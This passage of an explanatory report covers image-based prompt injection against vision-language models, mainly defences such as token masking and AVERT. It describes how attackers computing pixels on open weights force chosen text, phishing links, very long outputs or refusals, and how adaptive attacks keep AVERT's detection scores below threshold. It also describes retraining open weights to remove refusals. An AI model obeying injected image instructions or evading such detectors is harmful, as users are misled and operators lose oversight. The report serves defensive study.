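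A more obvious score, each token's influence on the probability of the first word, works badly when the attacker's text starts with a word the model would have chosen anyway, such as "I". In a test of this case, attacks succeeded 31% of the time with the obvious score and 25% with the new one, so the new score doesn't solve the problem. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also prove that their score ranks tokens almost exactly as the attacker's full loss would, if the gradient for the rest of the attacker's text points in nearly the same direction as $h_1$. That assumption may not hold, so the experiments are better evidence.

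In those experiments, masking reduced the average success rate of one family of attacks from at least 91% to at most 1.6% on three open models. The invitation to the malicious website appeared at most 5.5% of the time when the attacker had changed the whole picture. Attacks with a patch that could appear anywhere were harder to stop, and one still succeeded 13.6% of the time, down from 48.2%. The method added 0.22 seconds to an average of 3.28 seconds per answer.

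The method reduces accuracy because it masks tokens in every picture, including harmless ones. The main text of the paper reports virtually no loss on MM-Vet, a test of varied questions about pictures, but the appendix gives a drop from 62.3 to 56.8, and a similar drop on a test with very small objects. Nguyen and colleagues measured a much larger loss on questions about web pages, where Qwen2-VL's score fell from 60.7 to 36.8. In an ordinary screenshot, the most influential tokens may well be the ones that contain the answer.

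An attacker who knows about the masking can partly work around it. One strategy is to spread the attack over more image tokens. Another is to apply the masking at every step of the search, so that the picture has to work without its most influential tokens. With colour changes of up to 32 steps, the first strategy succeeded 4.6% of the time and the second 19.1%, compared with 82.7% without the defence. With changes of up to 64 steps, the rates were 26.4% and 31.8%. Zhang, Ma and colleagues ran these tests with jailbreak images, so the rates for a phishing message could differ.

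### How AVERT finds an attack

Nguyen and colleagues' defence, AVERT, intervenes only when an answer looks suspicious, to avoid damaging ordinary answers. It lets the model answer normally, looks for unusual patterns in how the model represents the picture, and tests whether the answer depends on them.

The patterns are in the model's attention heads, the components that let each token draw on other tokens. A head gives every token a "value" vector and combines these vectors into a weighted sum:

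$$z_i = \sum_{m \in \text{image}} a_{im} v_m \;+\; \sum_{m \in \text{text}} a_{im} v_m$$

The vector $v_m$ is the value of token $m$, and the weight $a_{im}$ determines how much it contributes to the result at position $i$. If an attack adds the same vector to the value of every image token, it affects the whole answer, whichever part of the picture gets the most weight. Nguyen and colleagues found such a shared shift by comparing attacked pictures with the originals. Removing it stopped 90% of the successful attacks made for one question and 54% of those made to work with any question. Removing a random direction stopped only 8%.

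A chatbot's operator doesn't have the original picture for comparison, so AVERT compares each upload with the average of 273 ordinary images. For every attention head, it calculates

$$w = B^{-1}\big(\mu(x) - \bar{\mu}\big), \qquad \lambda(u) = \frac{u^\top C(x)\, u}{u^\top B\, u}$$

The overall shift is the difference between $\mu(x)$, the head's average output for the upload, and $\bar{\mu}$, its average output for ordinary images. The matrix $C(x)$ describes how strong the head's outputs are in each direction for the upload, and $B$ does the same for ordinary images. Multiplying by $B^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions where outputs for ordinary images are weak. The ratio $\lambda(u)$ is large when outputs in direction $u$ are strong for the upload but weak for ordinary images. AVERT selects $w$ and the directions with the largest ratios, a total of 16 to 64 of each head's 128 dimensions,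 depending on the model.

Removing that much from every picture would also remove useful information, so AVERT first scores the finished answer in two ways:

$$s_{LC} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{t \in T}\big[\ell_t(q) - \ell_t^{\perp}(q)\big], \qquad s_{QI} = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\sum_{t=1}^{4}\big[\ell_t(q'_j) - \ell_t(q)\big]$$

Here $\ell_t(q)$ is the log-probability of the answer's $t$-th token given the user's question $q$, and $\ell_t^{\perp}$ is the same quantity after AVERT has removed the unusual directions. The first score, likelihood collapse, averages the drop over $T$, the three tokens that lose the most probability. The second, question independence, covers the first four tokens and replaces the user's question with three unrelated ones, $q'_j$, such as "What is the capital of France?" A genuine answer about a photograph should become very unlikely as a reply to that question, but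 a message the attacker has forced may not.

If either score reaches its threshold, AVERT flags the answer, and the model answers again with the unusual directions removed from the image tokens' values. Otherwise, the answer goes to the user unchanged.

In one example, an attacked image made Qwen2-VL answer a classification request with a caption about two zebras. The likelihood collapse was 5.91, meaning the three most affected tokens became about 370 times less likely on geometric average. The threshold is 3.59, or a factor of about 36. Under unrelated questions, the first four tokens became only about six times less likely, and AVERT flags any factor below about seven. The second answer described a street scene.

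Neither score depends on whether the answer is harmful, so AVERT can catch both a phishing link in a polite answer and dangerous instructions. The question-independence test probably helps little when the link comes at the end of a relevant answer, because the first four tokens depend on the question. The likelihood-collapse test suits this case better because it can pick out three tokens anywhere in the answer, including in the web address.

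### How well AVERT worked

On the four open models, four kinds of attack succeeded between 86% and 90% of the time on average without AVERT, and at most 0.6% of the time with it. The malicious link from self-interpreting images appeared in at most 1.8% of answers. On a newer model, Qwen3-VL, Nguyen and colleagues tested only fixed messages and attempts to leak the user's question. AVERT reduced the average success rate from 95.2% to 1.7%, although attacks in one of the twelve settings still succeeded 20% of the time.

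On the development data, which the researchers used to set up and check the defence, AVERT flagged 99.5% of successful injections and 5.2% of answers about clean images. With that 5.2% rate, a service receiving a million harmless uploads a day would regenerate about 52,000 answers unnecessarily, but nobody would have to review them, and most of the affected users would still get a usable answer. With AVERT, the models kept 96.2% to 98.5% of their performance across thirteen tests of ordinary ability. By comparison, cleaning every picture with DiffPure reduced Qwen2-VL's score on questions about documents from 93.3 to 14.0.

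AVERT flags long answers more often, so people who ask open-ended questions are the worst affected. It also increased the average time per answer from 2.00 to 4.25 seconds. It can only test a finished answer, so the chatbot can't safely show the text word by word as it is generated.

Stopping the attacker's message doesn't always give the user a correct answer. AVERT recovered a proper answer for 60% to 70% of attacked inputs, depending on the defended model, according to a language model used to judge the results. Many failures involved questions about things that weren't in the picture. When asked about the breed of a dog in a photograph without a dog, the defended model replied that it was a Dachshund.

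AVERT would also have to catch dialog poisoning early, because it changes only what the model takes from the picture and can't remove an instruction that has already entered the conversation as text. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this. They designed AVERT only for computed pixel changes, so it may be of little use against words printed in the image.

### Attackers who know about AVERT

The main tests assume an attacker who has the model's weights but doesn't know about the defence. Nguyen and colleagues also tried two strategies for an attacker who knows exactly how AVERT works. They attacked Qwen2-VL with colour changes of up to 16 steps.

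In the first strategy, the attacker searches for pixels that produce the attacker's text both normally and after AVERT has removed the unusual directions. Regenerating the answer may then produce the same message. Pictures made to work with any question succeeded 25.8% of the time against AVERT, compared with 84.4% without it. Pictures made for one known question succeeded 22.9% of the time against AVERT, compared with 75.0% without it.

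The second strategy also tries to keep both scores below their thresholds, so that AVERT never flags the answer. This made the attack much weaker. Pictures designed to work with any question never succeeded, even on an undefended model. Pictures designed for a known question succeeded 16.7% of the time without AVERT and 14.6% with it.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that AVERT tends to flag attacks strong enough to succeed, and that attacks that avoid its tests rarely work. That seems right for these two strategies, but a success rate of 25.8% is still a serious weakness. The test with unknown questions also used only 12 pictures, and a real attacker could choose the best of many more. An operator could refuse to answer whenever AVERT flags something. This would stop attacks that survive regeneration but not those that avoid the tests, and the operator would also refuse about one harmless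 question in twenty.

### Training the image encoder to resist attacks

A developer can also retrain the image encoder so that small pixel changes have less effect on its output. One method searches for the most damaging change to each training picture and adjusts the encoder to resist it:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

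Here $\phi_0$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ is the new one. The inner search looks for the change $\delta$, of at most $\epsilon$ per colour value, that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output for the clean picture. Training then reduces that distance. The new encoder should give nearly the same vectors as the original for ordinary pictures, so the developer may be able to leave the language model unchanged.

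An encoder that learns to ignore small changes usually loses some accuracy on ordinary pictures, because it may also miss small details that matter, such as faint print or a thin line on a chart. A larger $\epsilon$ protects against stronger attacks but tends to reduce accuracy further.

The choice of $\epsilon$ also determines which attacks the training covers. An encoder that withstood changes of up to 4 steps would stop the faintest of the working images that Bailey and colleagues computed for LLaVA. The attacker would then have to make more visible changes, but the encoder might not withstand 16 or 32 steps, or a patch whose pixels can change without limit. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the protection holds only for the retrained encoder, so a developer who switches to a different one has to repeat the training.

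## What open-weight models change

Publishing a model's weights helps both defenders and attackers. Defences such as AVERT, which work inside a model, require access to its weights, and so do attacks that compute pixels for one particular model. An attacker can use the weights to make an image that targets everyone who runs that model, and the image may also work on other models. An attacker can also ask the open model to write phishing emails, which takes so little skill that any added danger from images should be measured against it.

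### Images computed on the victim's own model

An attacker who targets an open-weight model can refine the image on an exact copy of the model the victim uses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, measured how much control this gives over the reply. They combined ten pictures, ten target texts and five questions into 500 tests on each of four open models, LLaVA, Phi-3, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL. On average, the models produced the target text in about 90% of tests. The published rates for Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical for four of the five questions, which looks like a copying error, so the figures for one of these models may be wrong.

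A standard gradient search had failed on LLaVA. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the jumps that occur when the search pushes out-of-range pixels back into the permitted range. They replaced this correction with a smooth function whose output always stays within the range, and used the directions of earlier steps to steady the search.

The tests favoured the attacker, who knew the exact question in advance. Neither of the two target texts shown in the paper, a warning and a conference name, contains a web address, and Wang and colleagues found longer texts harder to force. But not knowing the question may not hinder an attacker much, since Bailey and colleagues got their exact sentence from LLaVA 99% of the time with questions they hadn't used in the search.

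The same kind of control can also hurt the company that runs the model. With colour changes of up to 4 steps, Wang and colleagues made the models write at least 10,000 tokens in more than 70% of tests. Users waited over 200 times as long for answers, and the operator pays for the extra computing. Other images made the models refuse 88% to 97% of a set of questions they normally answered.

Newer open models have the same weakness, as the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues computed on Qwen3-VL showed.

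However, the attacker has to match the victim's model closely. Chen and colleagues computed pixels partly on the 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, and those pixels never worked on the versions with 32 and 38 billion parameters. So one picture can't reach everyone who uses Qwen, only those who use a particular size of a particular version. Many companies also fine-tune an open model on their own data, which changes the weights. The picture might still work after light fine-tuning, but the attacker has no copy of the fine-tuned model to test it on.

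### Printed words on current open models

Chen and colleagues also tried their printed-text attack on three recent open models, with the same two goals they had used on commercial models. The table gives the tool-call results for a single attempt and for a search of up to 1,600 queries.

| Open model | Private data | Tool call, one attempt | Tool call, full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 78% | 96% |
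| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 41% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 82% | 29% | 85% |

On the commercial models, a single attempt triggered a tool call 4% to 32% of the time, and the full search did so 47% to 85% of the time. The open models did worse overall, but the attack never uses the weights, so publishing them can't directly explain the difference. The open models are probably smaller, and their developers may have put less work into training them to ignore injected instructions. The groups also overlap, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than InternVL3.5-38B on tool calls after a full search, and InternVL leaked private data less often than any of the commercial models.

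The gap between commercial and open models is clearer with the older method of printing an ordinary instruction in the image. This method never extracted private data from the commercial models, but it did so 53% of the time on Qwen3-VL-32B and 11% on Qwen3.6-27B, so simple wording can still be enough against some open models.

Published weights make the search easier. Someone who sends 1,600 strange pictures to a commercial service has to pay for the queries, and the company may notice and close the account. An attacker running a private copy of an open model pays only for the hardware and for whatever model proposes new wordings, and nobody else sees the attempts.

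### Shared image encoders

Developers of open models often reuse an existing image encoder instead of training their own. Suppose models A and B use the same encoder, $\phi$. Leaving out the user's question, their replies to an image $x$ are

$$y_A = D_A\big(P_A(\phi(x))\big), \qquad y_B = D_B\big(P_B(\phi(x))\big)$$

where $P$ is the projector and $D$ the language model. The two models differ in $P$ and $D$, but $\phi(x)$ is the same in both. An attacker who changes the picture so that the encoder mistakes it for another picture has changed the input to both models, and needs only the encoder to do it.

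In 2023, *Jailbreak in pieces* used images that looked harmless to people but that a public encoder turned into nearly the same vectors as a picture of something forbidden. The user then added a harmless-sounding question, and the language model took the dangerous subject from the image. The attack didn't require the language model's weights. Matching the image to another picture also avoided the obstacle that had stopped Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who wanted to match an image to a written prompt.

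This gives the attacker some influence over what a model identifies in the picture, but much less over the words of its reply. In Zhu's test with cats and dogs, the transferred pixels produced the intended wrong breed at most 12.6% of the time, although the small and large versions of LLaVA had the same encoder. One of the older methods that Chen and colleagues re-tested computes its pixels on four versions of CLIP, a widely reused encoder from OpenAI. That method scored 0% on all six models, open and closed, even with no limit on the changes.

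A shared encoder helps an attacker more in making chatbots misread a picture than in making them deliver a phishing link. A misread picture could still matter to someone who relies on a chatbot to identify a pill or a plant. Developers can make both attacks less effective by retraining the encoder together with the rest of the model, because the attacker's public copy then no longer matches the encoder in use.

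### Phishing without an image

Publishing a vision-language model's weights adds risk to the extent that attackers can do more harm with them than without them. Criminals could deceive people long before such models were published. A 90% success rate on a laboratory test does not measure how much harm attackers can do, either with the weights or without them.

A rough comparison is possible with the email experiment by Heiding and colleagues, in which 54% of recipients clicked the link in a personalised email written by AI. If that rate held and every message arrived, 1,000 such emails would produce 540 clicks. Now suppose an attacker emails a doctored picture to 1,000 people instead. Say that 5% of them ask a chatbot about it and that a tenth of those use the model for which the attacker computed the image. These two figures are invented, and probably generous. With a 90% success rate and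 the 12% click rate of the experiment's generic emails, the expected number of clicks is

$$1000 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.12 \approx 0.5$$

This is about a thousandth of what the personalised emails would achieve. The attacker loses almost everyone at the first two steps, and a better attack image can't prevent this loss.

But if a company's assistant automatically reads every incoming picture and runs on a known open model, the first two factors become 1, and the same calculation gives 108 clicks, close to the 120 expected from generic emails. So the added risk lies mostly with services that automatically process strangers' pictures, and is very small for a person who occasionally uploads a photograph to a chatbot.

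An attacker can ask an open model to write phishing emails, and developers can't reliably prevent this, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It explained that attackers combine hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers offer illicit access to models, so criminals who lost access to open models could still get help from AI.

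The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) is about AI agents that break into computer systems, not image injection. According to Martin, the agency found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The post is evidence that criminals adopt open models when doing so makes familiar work cheaper, but not that they will use those models to compute images.

### Weights that nobody can recall

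A company that finds a weakness in a closed model can update the model on its own servers for all its users. A developer who has published weights can publish better ones, but the old copies remain on other people's computers. A picture that works on those copies will keep working as long as somebody runs them. Frequent updates to a closed model might also disable an attacker's picture by accident, while a downloaded model stays the same.

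A company that wants to replace a model may need months to do it. The food delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it might need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

The difference between open-weight and closed models is smaller than it first appears. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can switch to a new version or add a filter for all its customers at once. No developer has a complete fix for prompt injection, so recalling a model would mean replacing it with one that is harder to attack but still vulnerable.

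### Who is responsible

Four parties could have prevented a phishing link in an open model's answer: its developer, the company that hosts it, the company that built the application, and the user. Sometimes one company fills several of these roles, and a hobbyist who runs a model at home fills all of them.

Only the developer can train resistance into the model before release, and it is best placed to test the model and publish the results. But the developer doesn't know whether a customer will use the model to sort holiday photographs or to read invoices from strangers, and it doesn't control the filters around the model. Open-weight licences commonly exclude any warranty. IANS reports that Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid no Chinese model developer and had no commercial agreement with one. If such a model misled their customers, the companies would have no contract with its developer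 to rely on.

A host can screen uploads and install defences such as AVERT, but one that only rents out computing power may not know what its customers run and can hardly be expected to inspect their images.

The application builder seems to bear the most responsibility. It chose the model, knows where the images come from, and decides whether links in answers are clickable. It also tells customers what the product can safely do, the main subject of the American states' lawsuits against OpenAI. A small company may lack the expertise to test a model against images computed to manipulate it, but it can remove links the user didn't request without knowing machine learning.

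Ordinary users are the least to blame, because in most of these attacks the picture looks normal or only a little damaged, and users often can't tell which model is answering, let alone which version.

### What published weights give defenders

Outside researchers needed published weights to build AVERT and to test the masking of influential image tokens. On closed models, they can try only defences that need no access to the model's internals, like the seven that Chen and colleagues compared. Their paper also mentions ARGUS, a defence that uses activation steering (shifting a model's internal activations while it runs) to influence whether the model follows instructions. Researchers outside OpenAI couldn't try this on GPT-5.5.

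Published weights also let other researchers repeat an attack exactly, on the same model, years later. This matters because research groups disagree about what counts as a successful attack. When a company replaces a closed model, researchers can no longer check a published attack rate for the old one.

Attackers can read the same papers and practise attacking the defence, as Nguyen and colleagues did with AVERT. A secret defence might hold out longer, but if no outsider has attacked it, it could have an equally large hole that its owner doesn't know about. Companies with closed models can also adopt methods that outsiders developed on open ones. For image injection, the benefit to defenders is well documented, while nobody has confirmed a criminal case. That balance could change if more companies let open models read strangers' pictures automatically.

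A defence also works only if someone installs it. People who download a model usually get the weights and basic software to run it, and few will look for a research prototype that doubles the time each answer takes.

### How many companies run open models

On November 20, 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its concerns are dependence on China and security in general, not image injection, but its figures give some idea of how many systems run on weights that an attacker can download.

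The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that such models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. They looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees call the three "illustrative, not exhaustive".

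Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS points out that the extent of such use is hard to estimate from spending, because a company can download the weights without paying their developer.

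These numbers don't show how many people a malicious image could reach. The Qwen family includes models that process only text, and a model that summarises telephone calls doesn't need to process images. Airbnb's versions are also customised, so an image computed using the public weights might not work on them. The systems at risk would be those that accept photographs from outsiders and show the model's answer to somebody else. For example, if a guest attached a doctored picture to a complaint, the summary might include an instruction for an employee to open a link. Nothing indicates that this has happened at any of the three companies.

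The committees want American developers to produce a competitive alternative. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, reports their warning that removing the Chinese models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. Switching to American models would not prevent attacks that use the weights to compute changes to an image's pixels, since anyone can download American open weights too. The recommendations headed "Know What Is Running" are more relevant, because a company that keeps a list of its models and versions can at least find out whether a newly published attack affects it. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how models behave and how secure they are. For example, a test that uses only unaltered photographs would miss a weakness to altered ones.

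### What OWASP's list asks of developers

On August 3, OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, published a new list of the ten greatest risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection again ranks first. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents, the new entry on prompt injection includes attacks that hide instructions in images or audio files.

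The ranking rests mainly on a vote, which OWASP gave three quarters of the weight. The other quarter came from incident records, of which OWASP collected 7,714 and found 6,639 detailed enough to classify. Prompt injection wouldn't be in the top ten by number of incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to companies' efforts to stop such attacks, which keep successful ones out of public databases. That may be part of the reason, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or if victims never noticed them.

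The main advice is to assume that an attacker will eventually get the model to follow the wrong instructions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), developers should therefore restrict what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. This works well for agents, because a developer can remove tools the agent doesn't need. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that answers questions about pictures, because its answers have to reach the user, but the developer can still restrict parts of them, such as links.

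A separate entry covers the supply chain, including the base models that companies download. It recommends signatures and file hashes (short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it) because a model's documentation doesn't prove that the files are genuine. These checks protect against tampered weights but not against a malicious picture, because a matching hash confirms only that the company runs the published model, and the attacker has a copy of that model too.

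As Respan points out, OWASP's lists have no legal force, although auditors and corporate buyers often treat them as a minimum.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds developers, but its rules for general-purpose models don't mention injected images. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation and to tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations. A known weakness to altered pictures is arguably such a limitation. However, developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and basic information about it are exempt from both duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The exemption therefore covers many of the models whose weights an attacker can use to compute the altered pixels directly.

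The Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developers of systemic-risk models, open or closed, to carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A developer could reasonably include altered images in that testing. But these duties concern large-scale harm to society, and a few phishing links in a chatbot's answers would be unlikely to qualify.

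Article 15 addresses the problem more directly, although it applies to high-risk AI systems and not to general-purpose models as such. It calls for measures against "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to make a model err. High-risk systems include software that screens job applications, so the article would cover a doctored photograph in a CV, but usually not a picture that someone shows to a general chatbot. The provider of the screening software bears the duty, and may have built the software on a downloaded model without dealing with that model's developer.
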